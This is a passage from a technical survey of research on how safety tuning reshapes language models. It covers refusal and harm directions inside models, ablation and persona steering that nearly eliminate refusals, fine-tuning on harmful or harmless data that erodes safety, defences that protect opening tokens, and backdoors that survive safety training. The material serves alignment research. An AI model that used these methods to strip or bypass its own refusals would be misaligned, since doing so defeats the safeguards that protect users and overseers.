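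A proper study would need rare-event methods mainly for the tuned model, because base models often give enough harmful answers for direct sampling. If the tuned model gives none, the study should report a lower limit for the ratio of base risk to tuned risk. With a base risk of 70% and no failures in 10,000 samples from the tuned model, that limit would be about 2,300. Because wording matters so much, researchers should also average each model's risk over the same rewordings before calculating the ratio.

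Errors by the judge would tend to make tuning look less effective than it is. Suppose the true risks are 1% for the base model and 1 in a million for the tuned model, a ratio of 10,000. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, the measured ratio is only about 100. The two models also write differently, so a judge that is accurate on a tuned model's tidy answers may misclassify a base model's rambling ones.

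A base model may give few harmful answers because it often fails to answer the question. Tuning could then raise the risk for some requests by making the model better at answering, and the ratio of the base model's harmful-answer rate to the tuned model's would fall below 1. Prompting the base model to answer questions properly, without giving it safety instructions, would help separate the effect of safety tuning from the effect of becoming a better assistant.

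## Looking inside the model: probes and the refusal direction

Token agreement, swap tests and estimates of query risk all describe what a model writes or might write. They can't show whether tuning changed much inside the model, because models can produce similar outputs even when their internals differ.

Two models can produce the same token distributions from different internal vectors. The final layer turns a vector h into the token scores Wh. Suppose we rotate every h with a matrix R and replace W with WR⁻¹. The scores are then WR⁻¹Rh = Wh, so the token distribution stays the same on every text, although h now points in a different direction. Tuning starts from the base model's weights and is unlikely to produce such a perfect rotation. But it can change the internal computation in ways that don't affect the output on the tested text but greatly affect it on other text.

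A small internal change can also reverse a decision. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal exceeds 1, and the signal is about 1.2 on harmful requests and 0.1 on ordinary ones. Lowering the signal by 0.3 on every request stops the refusals without changing the answers to ordinary requests.

### Probes and directions

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, often several thousand, at every token position. These vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

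Many studies use a simpler method, the difference in means. They average the activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtract:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result is a direction, and a request looks harmful if its activations lie far enough along that direction. The usual way to compare two directions is to take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

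A successful probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tested this kind of direction on 39 versions of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developer released versions from many stages of training. They measured the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. The scores were above 0.9 even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. When they reworded the test requests with different vocabulary, the early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, because the direction had mostly picked up which words occur in harmful requests.

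To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it and check whether the behavior changes as well.

### A single direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one difference-in-means direction, the refusal direction, that strongly affected refusal. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

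In one case the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the model's loss on ordinary text barely changed. The original and altered models would presumably have very high token agreement on that text, yet they respond to harmful requests in nearly opposite ways.

Refusal may involve more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several distinct refusal directions, four of which produce refusals in noticeably different styles. This is compatible with the single-direction finding, since removing one direction can be enough to stop refusals even if others also contribute.

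Arditi and colleagues also took the refusal direction from each tuned model and measured how strongly the corresponding base model's activations pointed along it. Harmful and harmless requests differed along this direction in much the same way in both models. This suggests that tuning reused a direction learned in pretraining instead of creating a new one.

Some refusal behavior also appears before tuning. A comment under the forum post *Base LLMs Refuse Too* reports that Pythia 12B, a base model, refused 13% of harmful requests. The model was trained on a public text collection from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so it can't have copied ChatGPT's refusals. The comment also calls the model "pretty dumb", and some of the refusals were claims of incompetence.

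### The conflicting result from OLMo-3

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Refusal directions computed separately in the base and the tuned OLMo-3, using 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Noise doesn't explain the low value, because directions computed from different halves of the requests agreed almost perfectly within each model.

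The base and tuned directions were still somewhat related. Two random directions in this space would have a cosine of about 0.012. A stricter comparison, using random directions that match how the activations vary, rarely gave more than 0.070. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes the base direction as a weak precursor and the tuned one as mostly new. Over 13 versions of the model from late pretraining, the base direction settled into its final form but came no closer to the tuned one.

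The study contrasts this with a "moral subspace", a set of three directions that separate morally loaded from neutral text. The subspace had almost stopped changing by the end of pretraining, with a cosine of 0.999 between late versions. The paper repeatedly compares this 0.999 with the 0.155, which is misleading because the 0.999 only measures change within pretraining. Between the base model and the tuned model, the subspace's cosine is 0.757, a turn of about 41 degrees, which is still much less than the refusal direction changed. The subspace turned during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages did not change it.

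### How both results can be right

Arditi and colleagues asked whether a base model's activations differ along the tuned model's refusal direction, whereas Reblitz-Richardson asked whether the largest average difference in the base model's own activations points in that direction.

Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless requests are 10 units apart in the base model, and the tuned direction has a cosine of 0.155 with the line between them. The averages are then 1.55 units apart along the tuned direction. If the standard deviation within each group along that direction is 0.5, a threshold halfway between the averages sorts about 94% of requests correctly. If it is 3, the threshold sorts only about 60% correctly. The tuned direction can therefore separate requests well in the base model even when it is nearly perpendicular to the base model's own direction.

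OLMo-3 may be such a case, because the tuned model's activations vary unusually little along its refusal direction. But Reblitz-Richardson doesn't report how well that direction separates requests in the base model. Running both analyses on the same pair of models would show whether the results conflict.

Both OLMo-3 directions come from layer 16, so a difference in layers can't explain the low cosine. The token position is a more serious problem, because both directions come from a chat-template token just before the answer begins. The tuned model was trained extensively on this token, while the base model presumably had little training on it. The moral subspace comes from ordinary words, which are common in both models' training, so comparing 0.155 with 0.757 probably exaggerates how unusual the refusal direction is.

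OLMo-3 is also an odd model for studying refusal, because the tuned version refused only 25% of the requests in one test and about 17% of the most harmful ones in another. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in this model therefore reflects many harmful requests that it would have answered. Maruyama and Pace found that harm directions changed sharply at the same stage of OLMo-3's training, in every category of harm they studied. Part of the low cosine may therefore come from a general reorganization during supervised fine-tuning.

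### What transfers from the base model to the tuned model

Another way to compare two models is to take a direction from one and test whether it works in the other. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for several properties, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

The direction that separates true from false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, transferred almost perfectly from the base model to the tuned model. On six sets of statements, the base model's probe classified the tuned model's activations about as well as the tuned model's own probe did, with differences ranging from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 better. The base model's direction was also as effective as the tuned model's own at switching the tuned model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

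Refusal transferred much less well. The table shows how often three tuned models refused harmful requests after the researchers removed a refusal direction, and how often they refused harmless requests after the researchers added one.

| Tuned model | Harmful, no change | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless, no change | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
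| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions from base models have limited effect in tuned models. This holds for Llama and Gemma but understates the effect in Qwen, where removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%. Model family, size or pretraining data must affect the result. According to the comment on Pythia, outsiders also know less about the pretraining of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, so these base models may have seen text that resembles an assistant's answers.

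For Llama, the base and tuned directions came from the same layer but from different tokens near the end of the prompt, because the researchers chose the most effective position in each model. For Gemma and Qwen, both layer and position matched, so Gemma's poor transfer can't be due to a difference in either. OLMo-3 also looks less exceptional, since two other families show a large change when researchers recompute the base direction.

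Transfer from the tuned model to the base model works better. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tuned model's refusal direction also changed refusals in its base model. If that result holds, the base model can already turn activation along this direction into a refusal, and tuning may mostly have changed what causes the activation.

Another developer tuned a version of Llama 3.1 from the same base model as Meta's, using only supervised fine-tuning. The refusal direction from that version also worked fairly well in Meta's tuned model. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless ones. That the two directions are partly interchangeable suggests that both tuning efforts drew on something already in the base model, though similar training data could also explain it.

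Removing the fine-tuned version's own refusal direction reduced refusals only from 99% to 79%, so a single direction evidently doesn't control refusal in every tuned model.

### Knowledge and confidence

To locate factual knowledge, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its activations, one layer and position at a time, with those from the true one. They then mapped where this pushed the answer towards "TRUE". The maps for the base and tuned Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. However, the researchers set weak effects to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small differences.

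Swapping activations between the models revealed a change that the unchanged map did not show. The base model's activations nearly always worked in the tuned model, but the tuned model's activations often failed in the base model. Tuning had kept the old representations usable and added new ones that the base model could not use.

Tuned models also tend to be more confident than base models. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", which affect how widely a model spreads its probability without changing which token is most likely. They selected ten of these neurons in each model. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 had eight in common, and those eight had hardly changed, so the difference in confidence must come from somewhere else. An unchanged component is therefore weak evidence that tuning left the related behavior unchanged.

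### Recognizing harm without refusing

Tuned models usually refuse harmful requests, so a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. To separate the two, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, uses harmful requests that tuned models answer and harmless requests that they refuse.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered still clustered with other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing tokens, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse. The model thus seems to represent harmfulness first and form its response a few tokens later. According to a forum discussion of the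 paper, removing the closing tokens made tuned models refuse far less often.

For the OLMo-3 result, Reblitz-Richardson took the refusal direction from a template token, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal rather than harmfulness. The refusal direction could therefore change a lot while the model's representation of harm at the end of the request changes much less. Zhao and colleagues studied only tuned models, so their results can't confirm that harm representations came from pretraining.

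They also tried to show that the two directions have different effects. They asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction left it at "No".

The first half of this result is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgment, but the second half is weaker. A reply in the forum discussion explained that "refusal" in this test meant answering "No", which was also the correct answer for a harmless request. If the refusal direction only makes negative words more likely, the answer would stay at "No" even if the model's judgment changed.

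Zhao and colleagues also report that the harm signal remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning had made models accept harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found a larger change in code-writing models, whose harm-related representations rotated by 54.4 degrees on average after such training. A newly trained probe might still find the harm information after a rotation of that size. *HARC* (2026) responds to the separation between the harm and refusal directions with a fine-tuning method that couples them, and it reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

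### What the refusal decision depends on

If harm and refusal are separate signals, a model may have moral knowledge that doesn't affect its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of this knowledge affects refusals in OLMo-3, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. The test transferred part of the activations from one request to the other and measured how much the refusal signal changed, as a share of the change from transferring all the activations. It also measured a signal for whether the model was about to approve or disapprove of something.

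Increasing the transferred part from 1 to 16 moral directions raised the effect on the approval signal from 5% to 66%. The effect on refusal leveled off at about 25%, though the harm direction alone produced 33%. In this model, refusal seems to depend mainly on a simple harm signal and not on much of the moral information that affects judgment.

The evidence for a difference between refusal and judgment is suggestive at best, because it rests on only 42 pairs and one confidence interval for the gap includes zero. The results also differed in Llama 3.1, where the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, whereas in OLMo-3 accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. Llama's refusals therefore look much more closely tied to its moral knowledge than OLMo-3's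 do.

Refusal can also depend on the character the model is playing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona. Strengthening it in Llama 3.1 reduced refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen 2.5, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. The cosines between the persona and refusal directions were only −0.18 and −0.28, so the persona direction was not simply the reverse of the refusal direction.

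Most of the refusals Llama lost were replaced by incoherent or otherwise degenerate answers rather than useful harmful ones. Zhong and Li put 56.2% of all answers in this degenerate category and classified 42.2% as compliance. Counting only refusals would have made the model look far more dangerous than it had become.

They argue that the persona acts late, affecting whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. When they added the persona direction and then removed it, refusals in Llama returned to 96.8%, while removing a random direction instead had no effect. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly cancels their own change. Removing it two layers later is a more informative test, and it brought refusals back to 85.9%.

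The late effect also follows partly from the design. They added the persona direction at layer 20, so it could not affect earlier layers, including layer 11, where Du and colleagues found Llama's refusal direction. The experiment shows that a late change can override a refusal signal, but not that refusals in an unmodified model depend on its persona. It also included no base models, so it is unclear whether tuning created any such dependence.

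### Old knowledge, new connection

The most plausible reading of these studies is that models have much of their knowledge of harm before tuning, but the connection from that knowledge to refusal is largely new. The truthfulness results, the moral subspace, and Chen and colleagues' finding that a new final layer was enough to make a base model refuse all suggest that the knowledge is already there. Base refusal directions transferred poorly to the tuned Llama and Gemma models, which suggests that tuning creates much of the connection. The connection isn't entirely new, since base models sometimes refuse and Qwen's base direction worked well in the tuned model.

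This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, but it doesn't mean that tuning changes only style. If a base model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones but answers both, training it to refuse the harmful ones matters more than changing its tone.

Whether tuning made a small change inside the model depends on what researchers count. Removing a single direction can be enough to stop refusals, which makes the change look small, but many parts of a model can feed into one signal. Reblitz-Richardson also traced which parts of OLMo-3 produce the signal at that point. The most important attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, accounted for only 11.7% of the measured contribution from such heads, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. The ease of removing a signal is therefore weak evidence of how much tuning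 had to change to create it.

The location of the signal also helps explain why base and tuned models differ most at the start of an answer. If a tuned model has formed its refusal by the last token of the prompt, the refusal will show in the first word of the answer. Reasoning models may decide later. Reblitz-Richardson found that when the reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, described a harmless request as harmful, it led the model to refuse in all 7 cases, so the decision was not yet fixed when the prompt ended.

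## Testing how easily the tuning is undone

Some researchers argue that alignment must be shallow because a little further training removes it. Token agreement can't show how easily alignment is removed, since it compares the base and tuned models before any further training.

### What further training changes first

When Qi and colleagues trained the tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few updates. The loss, the gradient and the KL divergence from the original tuned model were all largest over the first few tokens, where safety tuning had also changed the model most.

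If the opening tokens matter this much, protecting them should preserve safety. Qi and colleagues tested this with a new training objective. Let p₀ be the probability that the original tuned model gave to a token of the training text, and p the probability it has now. The objective multiplies that token's usual gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β sets the strength of the protection. The weight w starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more probable. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token is ten times as probable as before, w is about 0.02 with a β of 2, but still 0.89 with a β of 0.1.

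They also used warm-up, a standard technique that keeps the first updates small. The table shows how often Llama 2 gave harmful answers after further training. The rate before that training was 1.5%.

| Further training on | Ordinary objective | Ordinary objective with warm-up | Protected opening with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
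| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

On harmful examples, the protection accounted for nearly all of the drop in the rate. Strong protection at every position lowered the rate further, to 0.5%, but it also stopped the model from learning new tasks. After training on mathematics, that version solved only 2.1% of problems, compared with 37.4% when the strong protection covered only the opening and 41.7% with no protection.

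On harmless data, warm-up alone gave most of the benefit. Without warm-up, the model with protected opening tokens still gave harmful answers 23.1% of the time after training on dialogue summaries. The results on harmless data are therefore weak evidence that those tokens need special protection.

Even the result on harmful examples doesn't show that the rest of the safety tuning is intact, because a model that still opens with a refusal rarely reaches the later positions where any damage would appear.

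### Why harmless data can weaken safety

Qi and colleagues suggest a reason why harmless data does damage. Tuned models often open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while answers in a specialized dataset usually start with the content. The first tokens therefore cause large updates, which may also disturb the openings of refusals. This would explain why making the first updates smaller helps so much.

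Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a more general theory. They measure the loss of safety as the KL divergence from the original tuned model on safety-related requests. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, this loss is approximately

½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's answers to those requests are to each direction of change. The theory assumes that a few directions are very sensitive and that training on an unrelated task initially avoids them. But the gradient turns as the weights change, and it can turn towards the sensitive directions. Movement along them then grows with the square of training time, t². Since the loss grows with the square of that movement, it grows as t⁴, so training twice as long would cause 16 times the loss.

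The experiments support parts of this theory but did not test the fourth-power law. A few directions did dominate F, and datasets that moved the weights further along them mostly caused more harm. This relationship was unclear for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that safety tuning made the model about 100 times less sensitive in most layers. Brief training on harmless data then raised the sensitivity of one part of the last layer 11.2-fold for refusals, but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They think this increase causes refusals to fail, but it could also be a symptom, because they calculated sensitivity from the gradients of fixed refusal texts, which tend to be larger when the model gives those texts a lower probability.

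A third theory concerns the variety of the tuning data. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how an update changes a, the share of a model's answers that count as aligned. For a single position, the simplest version of their result makes the change proportional to

a(1 − a) · Σ (p₊(v) − p₋(v)) · (t(v) − p(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Here p is the model's token distribution, p₊ and p₋ are its distributions in answers that end up aligned and not aligned, and t is the distribution in the new training data. Huang and colleagues call the part with t the driving force and the part with −p the rebound force.

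If a model refuses nearly every harmful request with the same first token, and its rare harmful answers start differently, the rebound force is about −1. If the refusals use ten different first tokens equally often, the force is only about −0.1. Uniform refusals should therefore be easier to lose than varied ones. In the experiments, models tuned on a fixed refusal template lost their safety faster than models tuned on varied refusals, even when the later training data was harmless.

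The formula does not refer to the base model, although the name "rebound" suggests a pull back towards it. The two forces cancel if the new data matches what the model already writes. Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces directly, and their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that further training should erode tuning much faster than pretraining, because pretraining uses far more data. They treat a model as a compressed version of all its training data, and conclude that further training worsens its fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. In their experiments, models with more safety tuning started out safer than those with less, but ended up less safe after training on unsafe answers. Models tuned to write positive film reviews showed the same pattern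 when trained on negative ones.

If this theory is right, any behavior learned from a small dataset is fragile, no matter how many tokens it changes. The theories of Springer, Huang and their colleagues also apply to skills other than safety. How quickly refusals disappear therefore means little unless it is compared with how quickly other skills do.

### Comparing refusals with other abilities

Guo and colleagues made such a comparison by giving tuned models the same brief training on ordinary instructions and measuring several abilities before and after. For science and news questions, they used separate copies they had first tuned on those tasks.

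| Ability | Llama 3.1, before → after | Qwen 2.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 100% → 40.4% | 100% → 32.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.1% → 47.2% | 73.7% → 68.7% |
| Science questions | 90.9% → 77.4% | 96.1% → 91.4% |
| News questions (text-overlap score) | 46.2 → 39.8 | 39.4 → 37.9 |

Safety clearly fell the most, but Llama's loss of general knowledge is larger than it looks. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. Llama lost about 42% of the points it had scored above that level, while Qwen lost about 10%.

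The science and news questions are also weak controls, because tuning had added little to those abilities. Llama was slightly worse at science questions after being tuned on them. Only Qwen's score on news questions had risen much, by 7.3 points, and it later lost 1.5 of those points.

Comparing percentages can also mislead. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it refuses, and further training raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1.5% to 87.9%. The log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement) have then risen by about 6.2. A drop of the same size would lower the probability of stating a fact correctly from 99.99% to only about 95%. Refusals may therefore disappear before facts because their log-odds were lower to begin with, even if training changed both by the same amount.

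Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied a skill that tuning had clearly created, which serves as a control here. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, then tuned it to answer questions about them. When they continued tuning it on questions about new people, accuracy on the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. The skill was unrelated to safety but disappeared about as abruptly as refusals do.

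Zheng and colleagues showed that the model still held the facts by briefly retraining it on half of the original group and testing it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% when they did this after the initial collapse, and to 96% when they did it after the full training on new people. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that such losses on ordinary tasks begin in the first few output tokens, as Qi and colleagues found for safety.

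Pretrained knowledge can disappear quickly too. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) selected facts that OLMo 2, a base model with 1 billion parameters, recalled correctly, then trained the model on new facts about invented people. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. It recovered as the model learned the new facts, although the old ones never appeared in the new training data. Later, recall of the old facts declined slowly.

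Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift shared by all the facts. Questions about different facts have similar internal representations, so the first updates push all of them in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts without erasing the differences between them. When the researchers removed the largest component from each weight update, recall largely returned, while removing a random component had no effect.

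When the new facts were about real products, continued training did not restore the old facts, but removing the largest component restored most of them. The study covers only one pretrained model, so such collapses may be less common in others. Still, if facts from pretraining can disappear and return like this, the rapid loss of a behavior is poor evidence that the model had learned it only superficially.

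### What remains after refusals disappear

Safety can return just as quickly. In Guo and colleagues' tests, after the brief harmless training, ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to 0%. Zheng and colleagues used ten refusals to raise a tuned Llama 2's score on a safety test from 0% to about 99%.

Guo and colleagues looked for the refusal signal inside the damaged model by converting its intermediate activations into token scores. The scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant words rose higher. This suggests that the refusal signal had survived but was weaker than the signal for compliance.

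The other evidence is weaker. Copying the last layer's activations from the undamaged model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal, but those activations almost completely determine the next token, so this result was nearly guaranteed. Starting one model's responses with the opening words of a refusal reduced its harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. But base models respond to such openings in much the same way, so the reduction doesn't show that any effect of the safety tuning remained.

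Huang and colleagues provide a better test. They tuned copies of a model for different lengths of time, then trained each copy in the opposite direction until it behaved roughly like the original again. When they repeated the first tuning, the copies that had first been tuned for longer relearned faster. This happened whether the tuning targeted safety, the sentiment of film reviews or broadly misaligned behavior. The first tuning had therefore left a change in the models that was no longer visible in their behavior.

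### Equal outputs, unequal durability

How durable a tuned model appears also depends on the method of further training. Guo and colleagues' standard tuned Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 6.2% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised that rate to 75.4%, but after fine-tuning with LoRA on the same examples it was 2.4%. The model's token agreement with its base model was the same at the start of both runs, so it could not have predicted both outcomes.

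LoRA may have changed the model less, since it also preserved nearly all of the MMLU score. With far more harmless data, harmful answers rose to 44.8% even when using LoRA.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared models with almost the same token distributions. In one experiment, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second one, the teacher, on English only. They then trained two students to reproduce the teacher's token distributions in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

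The KL divergence between each student and the teacher fell close to zero. But when Lee and colleagues trained the models on Korean, the student that had once been bilingual learned it much faster. The other student learned about as slowly as the teacher, which had never been trained on Korean. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

Two models with the same token distributions also have the same token agreement with any third model. The two students would therefore look about equally far from the original bilingual model, even though the change was much easier to undo in one of them. The experiment used small models that had lost an ability rather than assistants that had learned to refuse, and outputs can still differ in rare cases when the average difference is near zero. Even so, it is strong evidence that how hard a change is to undo depends on more than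 the model's outputs.

A model whose tuning is hard to remove, despite high token agreement with its base model, would show that tuning can be durable even if it changes few top-ranked tokens. Backdoors that survive safety training are probably examples of such tuning.

If a tuned model often disagreed with its base model about the next token, and its tuning was still easy to undo, that would show that changing many tokens doesn't make a behavior last. Qi and colleagues' version of Llama 2 with late refusals comes close to being such a case. It differed more from the base model deep into harmful answers than the standard version did, and its refusals lasted longer under further training. After training on dialogue summaries, it gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the standard version. But after training on harmful examples, the rate was still 55.2%, compared with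 88.9%. The version with late refusals had also received extra safety training, so the deeper changes may not be the only reason its refusals lasted longer.

A fairer test would tune several copies of one base model to refuse different things. One copy could learn to refuse harmful requests and another to refuse questions about cooking, from the same number of training examples with equally varied wording. Researchers would then give every copy the same unrelated training and track the log-odds of refusal, along with the log-odds of some facts learned in pretraining. If both kinds of refusal disappeared at the same rate, the fragility would come from how models learn to refuse rather than anything specific to safety.

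The researchers could also test whether token agreement predicts durability by varying how many positions each behavior changes. Agreement would be a useful predictor if behaviors that changed more positions consistently lasted longer under the same training.
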